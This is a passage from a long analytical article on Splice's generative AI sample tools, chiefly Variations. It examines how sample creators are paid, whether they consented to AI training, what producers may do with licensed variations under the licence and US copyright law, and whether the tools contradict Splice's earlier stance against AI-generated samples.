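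### Downloads without credits

A credit can count as payment only if the producer spends it, and some subscribers can license up to 100 samples a day inside a DAW without spending any credits. Splice includes this allowance for Studio Pro in its Creator and Creator+ plans and sells separate plans with the same limit for Ableton Live and Pro Tools. It also gives users of these DAWs a rotating selection of free sounds.

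Someone who used the full allowance would license 3,000 samples in a 30-day month. On the $19.99 Creator plan, they would pay two-thirds of a cent per sample. If Splice paid creators 4 cents for each, it would owe them $120. Few people probably want 3,000 samples a month, so Splice might be able to absorb the cost of those who do. It might also pay a lower rate for these licences, or divide a set share of subscription money among them. Its help pages on these plans don't mention creators' pay.

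The same uncertainty affects Variations. A producer could license a loop inside Pro Tools without spending a credit, then presumably find it in their library in the Splice Sounds plugin and generate variations from it. Each variation they kept would still cost a credit. The creator might therefore receive the usual payment for the AI version and a smaller one for the original loop.

### A fixed rate or a shared pool

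How much creators earn from variations depends on how Splice calculates pay for ordinary downloads. Suppose, hypothetically, that Splice pays a fixed 10 cents per download. A creator with 10,000 downloads earns $1,000. If variations bring 2,000 more downloads, the creator earns another $200, regardless of how many downloads other creators get.

Now suppose that Splice sets aside $1 million and divides it according to downloads. If there are 10 million downloads, each is again worth 10 cents, and the creator with 10,000 again gets $1,000. Variations then raise the total to 12 million downloads. Each is now worth 8.3 cents, so a creator who stays at 10,000 gets $833 and needs 12,000 to get back to $1,000. At the fixed rate, those extra 2,000 downloads earned the creator an additional $200.

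Wieduwilt (2026), in *Splice launches 3 GenAI tools (Variations, Craft, Magic Fit)*, raised this worry and advised creators to check their per-download rate before variations became common. Comparing that rate with later ones would be a good way to look for dilution, though a price change or a shift towards plans without credits could also affect the rate. No creator appears to have published such a comparison.

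Splice's publicity fits a fixed rate better, since "gets paid another credit" suggests that each credit has a set value. The plans without credits are easier to explain with a pool. Splice could also combine the two, or make the pool a percentage of its subscription revenue, so that it would grow if the AI tools attracted subscribers. In the example, the pool would have to grow by 20%, to $1.2 million, to keep paying 10 cents per download.

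### Do variations bring in new money?

Ms Mavy, the Belgium-based founder of Afroplug, said in the launch press release that the payment model creates more opportunities for the label's sounds to be used and "more ways for us to earn". Splice chose the quotation, so it's hardly independent, but there is good reason to agree with her. A producer who would once have rejected a guitar part because of its chords may now license both the original and a variation, which earns the creator a second payment for a version they didn't have to record.

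However, the producer still has the same number of credits. If a Creator subscriber who used to spend all 200 on different samples each month now spends 40 of them on variations, Splice still pays creators $8 in total at a fixed 4 cents. The creators whose loops were varied gain $1.60, and the creators of the 40 samples no longer downloaded lose the same amount. If those 40 credits had previously gone unused, creators as a group would gain $1.60. With a fixed pool, they would gain nothing in either case.

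So for creators as a whole, Ms Mavy's prediction depends on whether the tools lead producers to spend unused credits or to pay Splice more. That could happen, because producers who spend two credits instead of one to get a usable guitar part will run out sooner. Some will then move to a larger plan, while others will download fewer sounds.

Variations may also change which creators earn the money. Splice advertises the tool as a way to "move beyond popular, recognizable sounds". Until now, producers tired of the same loops had a reason to look for obscure ones, and Splice built a search filter called Rare Finds to help. If they can start from a famous loop and still get a unique sound, more credits may go to creators who are already popular. The tool could also bring credits to the creator of a little-known loop, if its original notes never suited anyone's song but a variation does. Splice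 has not released figures showing which sounds producers vary, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

### "Espresso" as a variation

Producers might now want to disguise a sound as famous as Oliver's "surf dad" loop. If Variations had existed in 2023 and Bunetta had used it to fit the loop to the chords of "Espresso", Oliver would have earned royalties on two credits instead of one, perhaps 8 cents instead of 4. He would have earned nothing from the song's streams in either case.

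Srivastava acknowledged this limit when Patel raised the example of "Espresso", calling it "the pro and the con of being royalty-free". Variations add another small upfront payment but don't change the other royalty-free terms.

Oliver got publicity from "Espresso". The song used the recording itself, so Pastel could find the guitar loop on Splice, and MusicRadar then named both Oliver and the pack. Any reader who licensed the loop would have earned him another payment. If Bunetta had used a variation with different notes, Pastel might have found no match, and Oliver might have missed that publicity.

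Splice says that every sample remains "traceable to its original creator", but this seems to refer to its own records. The company can tell that a subscriber licensed a variation of Oliver's loop, but it has no obvious way of knowing which song used the variation. Oliver recognised his drums in "Pink Venom" by ear, but he might not recognise a guitar part that he never recorded.

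## What were the models trained on, and did sample creators agree?

The credit for a variation goes to the creator of the source sample, but the tool's model also learned from other recordings, probably a great many. Splice says it used licensed material. It hasn't said whose recordings it used, whether the creators specifically agreed to AI training, or whether they earned anything from it.

### Three uses of one recording

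Splice could use the Jaded II guitar loop in three ways. Before releasing Variations, it could put the loop in the training data, from which the model learned how guitars sound and how people play them. A producer can later choose the loop as a source sample. If the producer likes one of the resulting variations, Splice licenses it to them as a new file.

| Use of the loop | Did the creator agree? | Does Splice name the creator? | Does the creator earn money? |
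|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Splice hasn't said | No list of training recordings is public | Splice has announced no payment for training |
| Serving as a source sample | Presumably by contract, but the contract isn't public | Yes, in the catalogue | Yes, when a producer licenses the loop |
| Resale as a variation | Presumably by the same contract | Splice says it can trace each variation to its source | Yes, when a producer licenses the variation |

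Creators earn credits when producers make variations of their samples, whether or not the model was trained on those samples. If a label adds a new loop to Splice tomorrow, its creator will earn credits when producers make variations of it, even though the current model wasn't trained on it. A loop from 2016 may have helped train the model and still earn nothing from the tool because no producer picks it.

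### What Splice has said about its training data

In its April beta announcement, Splice described Variations as "trained on licensed, royalty-free content". "Royalty-free" describes the producer's licence, which excludes AI training, so the term does little to explain Splice's own right to train. Splice's *Terms of Use* (2014, revised September 2025) prohibit subscribers from using its sounds "as source or training material" for AI models. Splice must therefore have got permission elsewhere, most likely through its contracts with creators and labels. As their distributor, it probably has much broader rights than a subscriber does.

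Splice also didn't say where the licensed content came from. In June 2023, Kakul Srivastava wrote in Splice's post *What's next* that "Splice AI is trained on our own library of Sounds". She was introducing Create, an earlier tool that picked compatible loops from the catalogue and layered them. The library is still the most likely source for Variations, since Splice already has those recordings labelled by key and tempo. But her 2023 statement doesn't show what a model released in 2026 was trained on.

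The two tools also affect creators differently. Create's output consisted of existing recordings, so producers had to spend credits on those sounds to export a combination, whereas a generative model can use what it learned from a loop without the producer licensing that loop.

Splice made its broadest commitment in *Responsible AI Principles* (2025), published that May: "We only train on sounds we have the rights to use." Srivastava had told Patel much the same two months earlier. This rules out copying music from the internet without permission and making a legal case for it afterwards. Wieduwilt (2026) contrasted Splice on this point with Suno and Udio, whose song generators he described as built on contested training data. Still, a company can have the right to use a recording even if its creator didn't think about AI when signing the contract.

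### Whose work is "your work"?

On its plans page, Splice promises, "We will never train AI on your work." A sample creator might conclude from this that Splice kept their loops out of its models. That conclusion would be hard to reconcile with the April announcement if the licensed content included Splice's own catalogue, as seems likely.

The promise makes more sense if it is addressed to subscribers. Splice is selling subscriptions on that page, and just before the promise it tells readers that they own everything they make using Splice. "Your work" would then mean a producer's songs and recordings, not the samples that Splice distributes. But many people are both subscribers and sample creators, so Splice should say which of their work it means.

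Splice has made narrower versions of this promise elsewhere. It says it doesn't train Variations on users' projects or personal data. In its 2025 terms, it also promises not to train machine learning models on audio that users upload to Create or record through its microphone feature. These commitments matter more now that producers can build whole songs in Splice's own DAW, which they can direct with voice and text commands, according to Synthtopia.

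Splice also learns from what its users do. Srivastava told Patel in March 2025 that users had made 28 million stacks, the layered combinations that Create produces. The stacks gave Splice information about "what sounds go well together", and she said it was using such data to build its AI tools. She didn't say whether that included training a model. A record that thousands of people paired one bassline with one drum loop may not count as a project or personal data, so Splice could probably learn from it without breaking its promises.

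### Does "licensed" mean that the creator agreed to training?

Splice opened its sample library in 2015 and released Oliver's Power Tools Sample Pack III in 2021, before most musicians had reason to think about generative AI. Contracts from those years may not mention it. Practical Law's *Generative AI Contracting in the Media Industry* (2024), a guide for lawyers, explains that licences written before generative AI usually don't specifically permit or restrict training. The licence holder has to work out whether more general wording covers it.

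A creator's contract with Splice might allow the company to modify the recordings and use them to develop its services. Splice could reasonably argue that this includes training a model. If the contract only allowed Splice to distribute the recordings to subscribers, that argument would be much weaker, and Splice would probably need a new agreement. The recordings would be "licensed" under either contract, but that would not show that the creator had agreed to AI training in particular.

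Splice doesn't appear to publish these contracts. In its public rules for sample creators, Splice reserves the right to end its agreements with them "pursuant to their terms", but it doesn't mention AI training.

Wieduwilt noted at the launch that Splice's press material didn't say whether creators had a choice. He found no opt-in and no announced opt-out, and suggested that Splice might be relying on implied consent through the terms of service creators accepted when they uploaded their sounds. He may be right about implied consent, but the public terms of use don't provide it. They set out what subscribers may do with the catalogue, and they let Splice use users' own audio only to operate the service. Any permission to train on the catalogue must be in the separate agreements with creators.

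Splice offered Variations for any sample in its catalogue, which also suggests that it didn't ask every creator to opt in. Some would surely have refused, and others who made a pack years ago would never have answered, leaving large parts of the catalogue unavailable. Splice much more likely relied on its existing contracts, or amended them in a way that didn't require each creator to reply. This reasoning applies to the use of loops as source samples but not to training, since Splice could have trained the model on a smaller set.

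If the label 91Vocals supplied the Jaded II loop, it may have agreed to AI training on behalf of a guitarist who never heard about it. Whether the label had that authority depends on its contract with the guitarist, which Splice may not have seen.

A creator who agrees to AI training may still not have every right that Splice needs. Splice requires creators to obey the licences of any software they use to make their samples, and some of those licences restrict AI training. Splice's own terms, for example, forbid training AI models on the presets in Splice INSTRUMENT. If a creator made a loop with another company's instrument under a similar restriction, the creator's permission might not be enough for Splice to train on the loop.

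### Does Splice pay for training?

After the sentence about training rights in its principles, Splice promises that when sounds "contribute to AI-powered features", "the people behind them get paid". A recording in the training data contributes to the feature, so on a plain reading Splice owes its creator some payment for that use.

Splice has explained only one payment, the credit for a source or a variation. The people whose recordings trained the model don't receive a share of it unless they also made the source. Splice may have paid labels separately for training, or included that payment in the price of new packs, but it has announced neither.

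If the model was trained on the Splice catalogue, a separate payment for training is arguably unnecessary, because the creators whose samples trained it are largely the same people who earn credits when producers use it. Paying for sources is also much simpler than working out how much each of several million recordings contributed to the model. But creators with popular loops gain the most from this arrangement, even though loops that nobody downloads may have contributed just as much.

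Adobe says that it pays contributors to Adobe Stock, its library of licensed images and other media, for the use of their content in training its Firefly models. Like Splice, Adobe trained a generator on work that people had supplied for customers to license. Splice has made no equivalent statement about paying its creators for training.

### Consultation

Splice responds to concerns about creators' involvement by saying in its principles, "We talk to creators before we ship, not after." It names Soundcheck as the way it does this at scale. On its Soundcheck page, Splice also wrote that creators who make creative AI possible must be "included in the process" as well as compensated.

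In its September 2025 announcement of Soundcheck, which bermudagold reproduced on the KVR forum, Splice said that more than 50 producers and sample creators had tested the tools over the previous 12 months. Testing therefore began well before Splice released Variations, early enough for the testers to influence it. Splice said their job was to try out ideas, shape features and report what wasn't working.

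The first 50 Soundcheck testers couldn't give permission for other people's recordings. Some were producers who may never have sold a sample, and Splice then opened Soundcheck to its customers, who are mainly users of the catalogue. A tester might persuade Splice to add a better pitch control, but nothing in Splice's description suggests that another creator could use the process to keep a loop out of the training data.

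The creators who have spoken publicly are supportive. Oliver said in the launch material that Splice was "building with creators", according to Music Business Worldwide, and the producer KSHMR praised the tools as groundbreaking. Splice selected both quotations, and neither man discussed what his contract allowed. Independent accounts from sample creators are hard to find, but that doesn't show that they agreed. Some may not know what their contracts permit, and others may not want to criticise a company that pays them.

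In the same principles, Splice promised "No buried footnotes. No vague reassurances." It could keep that promise by publishing the clause that permits training and the date it began appearing in creators' contracts.

### What Fairly Trained would require

The non-profit Fairly Trained certifies generative AI companies for licensing their training data. Wieduwilt measured Splice against its framework, which he described as requiring creators to knowingly agree before their work is used to train an AI system or as input to one. Fairly Trained's rules are less demanding, because they cover only training data, not the source material a model receives when someone uses it, and they accept consent from an intermediary.

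According to Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, every recording in the training data must meet one of four conditions:

- someone with the necessary rights explicitly provided it for training, under a contract
- it has a suitable open licence
- it is in the public domain worldwide
- the developer owns it outright

A licence from an organisation that licenses from creators, such as a record label, counts as consent. If 91Vocals signed a contract with Splice that specifically covered AI training, the Jaded II loop would qualify, whether or not anyone asked the guitarist. A recording that Splice owned outright would qualify without that contract. A loop that an independent creator supplied in 2018 under general distribution terms is the difficult case. Even if those terms were broad enough to make training legal, it would be hard to argue that the creator had explicitly provided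 the loop for training.

Fairly Trained acknowledges in its *FAQs* that creators disagree about whether an intermediary's consent is enough, and whether they need an opt-in or only an opt-out. It leaves those questions open. It says it certifies consent rather than payment because rights-holders who can refuse can demand money, credit or anything else as a condition of agreeing. Splice has instead started with a payment that it sets itself. A creator who can't refuse has much less power to negotiate that payment.

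Neither Splice nor ElevenLabs was on Fairly Trained's list of certified companies in December 2025, four months before Splice announced the three tools. A company may have many reasons for not applying, but cost is unlikely to be one, since the highest fees are $500 to apply and $6,000 a year.

Splice is connected to the scheme through Kits AI, the voice company it bought in January 2026. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* announced the certification of Kits AI's voice and instrument models, including a library that pays singers per download for voices they had supplied for training. RightsTech's *‘Fairly Trained’ debuts tougher standards for ethical AI certification* (2024) dates the update to August 2024. The certification required annual review and covered only those models, so it is not evidence about Variations.

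The same update made companies disclose which parts of a system are certified and which aren't. This is relevant to Splice because a music generator may combine several models trained on different recordings. In a system like MixAudio, for example, one network compresses the audio and another generates the new part. Splice describes Variations as trained on licensed content, which presumably covers every component, but Splice hasn't listed the components.

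### Stricter forms of consent

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for performers and recording artists, has negotiated stricter consent rules for digital copies of a singer's voice. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), the artist must consent in a separate document that gives reasonably specific details of the intended use. A clause inside a royalty agreement isn't enough, and the rules generally prohibit blanket consent. These rules don't govern training on guitar loops, but a broad clause in an old Splice contract would fall well short of their standard.

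The music licensing company Audiosocket is a closer comparison to Splice. It has a separate addendum for generative AI, and artists can opt out of future uses at any time. According to Audiosocket's *Generative AI Addendum FAQ*, existing licences remain in force after an artist opts out, and developers don't retrain models that have already been trained on the music, though the artist continues to receive revenue from those uses.

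Splice would face the same limit. It could fairly easily let the Jaded II guitarist opt out of being a source by removing the Variations option from that loop, but removing the loop from a trained model would generally mean retraining the model without it. If Splice discovered that someone had submitted a stolen recording, it could delete the file from the catalogue that day, but any effect the recording had on the model would remain.

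### Universal and ElevenLabs

Splice's partnerships could bring in recordings from outside its own catalogue. In December 2025, it announced a collaboration with Universal Music Group, the world's largest record company. Sound On Sound's *UMG & Splice to collaborate on AI tools* describes the agreement as a joint exploration, with a plan for commercial tools still in development. The companies said they would look at AI-powered instruments and ways for Universal's artists to bring their own sounds into Splice's AI tools.

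According to Wieduwilt, Srivastava later said at HumanX, a technology conference in San Francisco, that the collaboration included training on Universal's catalogue "the right way". She may have meant that each artist would choose whether to take part, or only that Universal would grant a licence. Fairly Trained would accept the label's licence, but a singer who signed with Universal 20 years ago might not regard it as their own consent. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) raises similar doubts about a deal between the AI company Sonilo and the distributor Symphonic, under which artists are promised payment for training.

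There is no sign that Variations was trained on Universal's recordings. Splice described the model's training data as royalty-free, which commercial records by Universal's artists generally aren't.

Splice's promise to train only on sounds it has the rights to use doesn't cover the models in its partnership with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company best known for synthetic speech. PLAYY. Magazine's *Splice and ElevenLabs partner to develop fairly compensating AI music tools* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the two companies announced tools for release later that year. The tools would use ElevenLabs' foundational music models, which are general-purpose models that other companies can build products on. ElevenLabs had already trained these models, so Splice could keep its promise and still sell a tool whose model was trained on recordings Splice had never licensed.

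ElevenLabs may still have had permission for the recordings it used, but Splice's customers would have to rely on ElevenLabs' assurances as well as Splice's. *The Record Labels Are Done Fighting AI. Now They Want a Cut* (Dellinger, 2026) reported in September that Universal has its own agreement with ElevenLabs, but that agreement can't replace those assurances because it begins with a separate platform for fans to remix songs. Fairly Trained avoids this gap by holding any third-party model to the same rules as a company's own. Splice could do the same by extending its principle to every model it uses.

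Splice has promised that products from the partnership will compensate the original sample creators "with every use", according to RightsTech's *Splice Inks ‘Responsible AI’ Deal with ElevenLabs*. If a producer reshapes the Jaded II loop with an ElevenLabs model, the loop's creator should earn money even if the model wasn't trained on it. Musicians whose recordings were used to train the model would have to seek any payment from ElevenLabs.

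## Who owns a variation, and what may a producer do with it?

A producer who licenses a variation gets lasting permission to use it in songs, including commercial ones, but doesn't own it. Another producer could get something very similar from the same loop. Under current US law, the producer probably also can't claim copyright in an unedited variation. These limits matter little to someone finishing a song, unless they also want to sell the sound or stop others from copying it.

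### What the licence permits

Splice says that variations are royalty-free and that the source sample's licence covers them. At the launch, it confirmed that producers could use everything the tools make in commercial work, according to Music Business Worldwide. The licence is in Splice's terms of use, but the September 2025 version is about six months older than Variations, and its section on samples doesn't mention the tool. The statement that the licence covers variations comes from Splice's help pages.

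Under Splice's terms, a producer may combine a sound with other sounds in a new recording. They may also use it in a film, game, radio programme or similar work, even on its own. A producer who licenses an A minor variation of the Jaded II guitar loop can build a song around it and license the song to a television series. The song can open with eight bars of unaccompanied guitar, because Splice allows a soloed sample as part of a larger recording. Releasing those eight bars alone as a finished track would probably break the licence.

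The permission is perpetual, so a producer who cancels keeps the rights they had when they downloaded the sound. But under the terms, any unauthorised use "terminates the licenses granted by Splice". Read literally, this means a producer who sold one variation in a sample pack could lose the right to use every other sound they had licensed.

The main limits are that a producer may not:

- distribute a sound in isolation, as a loop or sound effect, or as material for another sample, even after modifying it
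- put it in a new sample pack or use it to compete with Splice or its licensors
- re-record it, for example by hiring a singer to perform the same vocal
- use it as source or training material for an AI model
- use the sample creator's name or picture without written permission, even to credit them as a featured artist

The words "even after modifying it" matter for Variations because the tool modifies sounds. Without those words, a subscriber could license one popular loop, generate 20 versions and sell them as a pack.

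Under the AI rule, a producer who uploaded the Jaded II loop, or a variation of it, to another company's music generator would break the licence. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid Variations, which uses a sample as source material for a generative model, but Splice obviously permits its own tool.

The terms also generally forbid using sounds without spending credits, except in promotions, but Splice has since made a large exception for variations. According to Splice's *How to use Variations in Ableton 12.4+*, subscribers on the Creator, Creator+ and Splice x Ableton Live plans get unmetered downloads of variations in Ableton Live. The same licence covers these variations, but the creator's pay for them is as unclear as for other downloads without credits.

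### "You own everything you make"

On its plans page, Splice promises, "You own everything you make using Splice. No strings attached." The first sentence is nearly true for a song. Under the terms, the producer owns whatever they add to the samples, such as a vocal or a bassline, but not the samples themselves ("you will not own the Sounds"). If the producer sells the song to a record label, the label owns those additions outright but gets only a sublicence to use the samples.

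Most buyers won't mind a lack of exclusive rights, but some platforms and music libraries require them for every sound in a track. Splice acknowledges that nobody can offer those rights for its samples.

The promise is harder to apply to a variation alone. A producer makes it using Splice, so they could reasonably expect to own it, but Splice puts it under a licence for sounds that are "licensed, not sold". The word "everything" is also too broad because Splice tells free users of Create, in *Do I own the music I make with Create?*, that they don't own the loop combinations they build.

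Splice also describes a Craft instrument as "entirely yours". Under its 2025 terms for Splice INSTRUMENT, users don't own the presets and can use the plugin only while they have an account, though they may keep using any music they made with it. Those terms are older than Craft and may not cover instruments that a producer crafts. If they do, a producer who closes their account keeps the guitar parts they have recorded but can't play new ones.

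### Is a variation exclusive?

A producer's licence to a variation is non-exclusive, as it is for any Splice sample, although Splice calls a variation "something unique to you" and promised in the beta announcement to turn a familiar sample into something ["unmistakably yours"](Splice). The licence doesn't rule out Splice offering one producer's variations to others, but Splice has given no sign that it does so, and it keeps them in that producer's Created tab.

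A more likely problem is that two producers choose the Jaded II loop and both ask for A minor at 90 BPM. If Variations starts from random noise, as many generators do, they will get different files, but both should still sound like the same guitar, and some phrases may be alike. A simple drum loop leaves even less room for difference. Splice doesn't promise that two producers' results will differ by any minimum amount.

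Variations should therefore make overlaps like the one between Asher Monroe and Justin Bieber rarer, but they don't rule them out. It is fair to call the file "unique", but the producer gets no right to stop other people from using similar files.

### What US copyright protects

The licence governs what the producer owes Splice, while copyright determines whether the producer can stop third parties from copying the music. The main official guidance on AI is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. In the second part, published in January 2025, the Office concluded that copyright doesn't extend to purely AI-generated material, or to material over which a human had too little creative control. Copyright does protect human work that remains perceptible in an AI output, as well as a human's creative changes to the output. The Office judges each case separately, and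 courts can disagree with it.

Courts have so far supported the Copyright Office's position in the clearest cases. Federal courts upheld its refusal to register an image that Stephen Thaler said an AI system had created by itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. That decision left the ruling in place but didn't settle how much human control copyright requires, since Thaler hadn't claimed to be the image's author in the ordinary sense.

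*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in Colorado, is closer to a producer's situation. Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a prize-winning picture and compares this to using a camera. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the Copyright Office asked the court in January 2026 to uphold its refusal to register the work, arguing that Midjourney had created the expression Allen was claiming. Allen replied the same month, and Artificial Inventor's case summary, *Allen v Perlmutter*, lists no ruling or other step after that. A win for Allen would help producers who claim to control what Variations generates.

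### An unedited variation

Suppose a producer chooses a minor scale, turns up the weights for D, F and A, generates five versions and keeps the third. The US Copyright Office would probably not consider this authorship. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office found that even when users add weights to their prompts or revise them many times, the AI system still decides how to carry out the instructions. The Office compared resubmitting prompts until something acceptable appears to "re-rolling the dice", and generating another five guitar parts to choose the best is much the same.

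The producer's best reply is that pitch weights control music more directly than words control a picture, and the Office said that tools with much closer control might lead to a different conclusion. But the weights only make some notes more likely, and the model still determines their order, rhythm and phrasing.

A variation is also based on a human recording, and the Office has dealt with a similar case involving an image. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI system a hand-drawn illustration, which it turned into a realistic image called *Rose Enigma*. The Office registered the image but protected only the parts of the drawing that were "clearly perceptible in the deposit and separable from the non-human expression", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). By the same reasoning, copyright could protect whatever a listener can still hear of the original guitar part, but that right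 would belong to the guitarist or the label, because the producer didn't make the original.

Copyright in the original sample may give its creator little protection against a variation. Chris Weston, a lawyer at the US Copyright Office, says in *US Copyright Office on AI* (Lord, 2025) that a song involves separate rights in the composition and the sound recording. If Variations replaces the notes, little of the composition may remain. The recording right covers only the recorded sounds themselves, and US law lets other people imitate those sounds in an independent recording. A court would have to decide whether a model that generates new audio of the "same" guitar has copied the recording or imitated it.

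A given variation may therefore have no copyright owner. The licence would still bind the subscriber, but someone else who copied the guitar part from the finished song would have no contract with Splice.

### A heavily edited variation

The producer has a stronger copyright claim if they cut the eight bars into separate strums, discard half and build a new riff from the rest. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes the US Copyright Office's test, which is whether the human changes themselves "meet the standard for copyright protection". That standard requires only a little creativity, so the new riff would probably qualify, but trimming the ending or turning up the volume wouldn't. The producer would own the new arrangement but not the strums inside it.

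Even if the producer held the copyright in the arrangement, selling the riff as a loop or putting the arrangement in a sample pack would breach Splice's licence, because its restriction covers modified sounds.

A producer who starts with their own playing has a stronger claim. The Office registered "Where That Came From", a 2024 recording by the country singer Randy Travis, whose health problems limit his speech. His production team recorded another singer and used AI to make the vocal sound like Travis. The Office regarded the AI as a tool because a human performance supplied the expression. Splice is unclear about whether Variations accepts producers' own recordings. If it does, a producer could claim whatever remained perceptible of their own performance.

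### A song containing a variation

Using AI material in one part of a song doesn't remove copyright protection from the rest. If Bunetta had used a variation of Oliver's loop in "Espresso", copyright would still cover the bassline, the lyrics and Carpenter's vocal. The songwriters couldn't claim the guitar part as their own, just as they can't claim Oliver's original loop now. Unlike the variation, the original clearly has an owner, who can object when a stranger copies it.

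A track made entirely of variations would have much weaker copyright protection. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office registered the human-written text and the selection and arrangement of the AI-generated images, but not the images themselves. A producer who layered eight variations could similarly claim copyright in the arrangement, but would have little power to stop someone from taking one of the loops.

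Applicants who register a song in the US need to disclose any AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim. By April 2025, the Copyright Office had registered more than a thousand works on that basis, according to Lord. The rules may differ abroad. A Chinese court, for example, recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture because its maker had shown enough creativity in prompting the system and revising the result.

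### Automated claims and disclosure

YouTube and some distributors scan uploads for matches with registered music. In 2023, Splice explained that these scans can wrongly flag songs that use royalty-free samples. If the scanner treats a loop as a distinctive part of one registered song, it flags every later song that uses the loop prominently. Vocals and long, unaltered instrumental loops cause the most problems.

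Variations should reduce false claims, since fewer songs will contain exactly the same audio. Some false claims will remain, because a variation may still resemble the original or another producer's version closely enough to match.

A producer who receives a claim can dispute it with a certified licence from Splice. For a variation, Splice directs producers to the certificate for the source sample. Whoever reviews the dispute may not see that a certificate for an E minor loop at 71 BPM covers a guitar part in A minor at 90 BPM, so the producer may have to explain the connection.

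The certificate also helps with disclosure. Splice warns that most distributors require artists to declare licensed third-party material, even if it is royalty-free, and that most organisations that collect songwriters' royalties have a similar rule. These rules apply to variations as well as ordinary samples.

Splice's licensing FAQ and its instructions for Variations contain no advice about disclosing AI use. If a distributor asks whether a track contains AI-generated audio, a producer who used a variation should say yes, because a model generated the file in the song. Splice's description of its catalogue as "human-made" applies only to the source sample. The certificate won't settle the question, since it proves only that the producer had permission. Producers would do well to note which parts came from Variations while making the song, because they will need the same information to register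 it for copyright.

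## Do AI variations fit Splice's refusal of AI-generated samples?

In October 2024, Kakul Srivastava said Splice would not use generative AI to build a sample library. The following March, she said it did not accept AI-generated samples into its catalogue. By April 2026, Splice was selling model-generated audio. As far as outsiders can tell, it has still kept such audio out of the catalogue, because each variation goes only to the producer who asked for it. But Srivastava also said producers come to Splice for sounds made by people, and Variations is harder to reconcile with that statement.

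### AI for finding sounds

Splice's first AI features selected from existing recordings. The earliest, Similar Sounds, which Splice's company timeline dates to 2019, searched for samples that resembled a given one. A phone app called CoSo, short for Complementary Sounds, later layered samples into stacks, and it became Create Mode in 2023. At first, producers started each stack by choosing a genre. Rekkerd reported that an update let them start from any loop, switch genres and shuffle the layers.

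Every sound in a stack came from a sample creator, so Splice could easily oppose AI that replaced musicians. In a June 2023 letter for Splice, Srivastava wrote that AI should assist in making music "but never replace human creativity". That August, she said in Radio X's *Splice's AI Tool Doesn't Go the Push-Button Route for Song Creation* (2023) that Splice found aspects of generative AI "disturbing".

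### What Srivastava ruled out

In *It's harder to put creators in the centre* (2024), MusicRadar asked Srivastava whether Splice would consider using generative AI to build new samples. She said the power of these tools wasn't "oh, we can generate a sample", and that users valued samples made by people. She said Splice was "absolutely" working on generative AI, but would use it to build better tools, not to generate a library. She compared this to wanting Nike to use AI to design a better running shoe, not to invent a robot to run for her.

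Srivastava went further in The Verge's interview of 24 March 2025. Patel read her a remark by Mikey Shulman, chief executive of the song generator Suno, that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. Srivastava called push-button tools "insulting" to people who care about the creative process. She also told Patel that Splice did not allow AI-generated samples into its library.

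Patel asked why AI audio that was good enough for a hit record wasn't good enough for the library. Srivastava replied that it mattered whether AI had generated the sample or served as a tool "to bring a human creator's idea to life". Splice would accept a sample creator who used AI for mastering, the final polish of a recording, and would welcome a "Stevie Wonder of the AI age". It would reject someone who typed in prompts and submitted the results in bulk. Patel said he didn't know how to write that distinction into a rule Splice could enforce consistently. Srivastava said Splice knew its creators personally and that it wasn't difficult to tell the two apart.

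She objected for two separate reasons: the catalogue should contain sounds that people made, and the producer should do the creative work instead of pressing a button.

### Soundcheck

Splice opened its generative prototypes to customers on 3 September 2025, through its Soundcheck programme. Srivastava described a year of earlier tests in Splice's *From inspiration to expression* (2025), so those tests must have started around September 2024, before both interviews.

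This makes it unlikely that Splice simply changed its mind. When Srivastava told MusicRadar that Splice would not "generate" a library, the company was probably already testing tools that generated audio from library sounds. She likely meant her promise to cover only the library, but her readers could not have known what Splice was testing.

Soundcheck offered four prototypes. Variations and Play each started from one sound. Blend and Transform drew on several, so a single result could have two or more human sources. Transform let a producer "flip and combine" the timbre and structure of loops, and in June 2026 Splice's Soundcheck page still listed it as "in the lab". Splice called its approach "sound-first", meaning that a producer starts from a beat, bassline or melody rather than a text prompt.

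At the April launch, Alejandro Koretzky told Music Business Worldwide that Splice's first generation of tools had helped producers discover sounds, and that the company was now making the catalogue itself "more adaptable and contextual".

### Generating and transforming

Time-stretching transforms a recording, because the software calculates the whole result from the original audio. A text-to-sample tool generates a sound from a description and what its model learned in training. With ILLUGEN, from the audio software company Waves, a producer types a request for a vocal or a melody and gets a new sample, according to *Waves and Steinberg collaborate to bring ILLUGEN 2.5 sample creation* (2026).

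Variations has something in common with both. Its model generates new audio, but it needs a recording to start from.

| Tool | What the producer supplies | What the producer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Similar Sounds | A sample | Existing recordings that resemble it |
| Create Mode | A genre or a loop | Existing recordings in layers |
| Variations | A licensed sample, a key, a tempo and note preferences | New audio from a model |
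| ILLUGEN | A text description | New audio from a model |
| Suno | A text description | A complete song |

Judged by what the producer supplies, Variations belongs with Splice's older tools. Judged by what comes out, it belongs with ILLUGEN.

### Why Variations looks like a reversal

Splice's wording supports the charge that Variations conflict with its refusal of AI-generated samples. Its plugin FAQ says that Variations can "generate unique versions" of samples, and its press release referred to "AI-generated outputs". In the beta announcement, Splice said that a variation "isn't a duplicate". A producer who licenses one therefore gets a new loop that a model made, often for one credit, the same price as a loop that a guitarist played.

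It also makes little difference to the producer whether Splice stores generated samples or makes them on request. Running Variations once on each of the three million sounds in the catalogue would produce 15 million files. Splice has no such library, but a subscriber can generate almost any of those files on request.

Srivastava also told Patel that Splice's customers were "not really interested in computer-generated samples" and that selling them was clearly not the company's strategy. Thirteen months later, Splice was promoting a tool that makes them. Customers may have objected only to samples with no human source, but she didn't say so.

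The tool can also come close to push-button creation. A producer who accepts the default settings clicks "Create Variations" and gets five finished loops. Their only musical decisions are which sample to start from and which result to keep.

### The case for Splice

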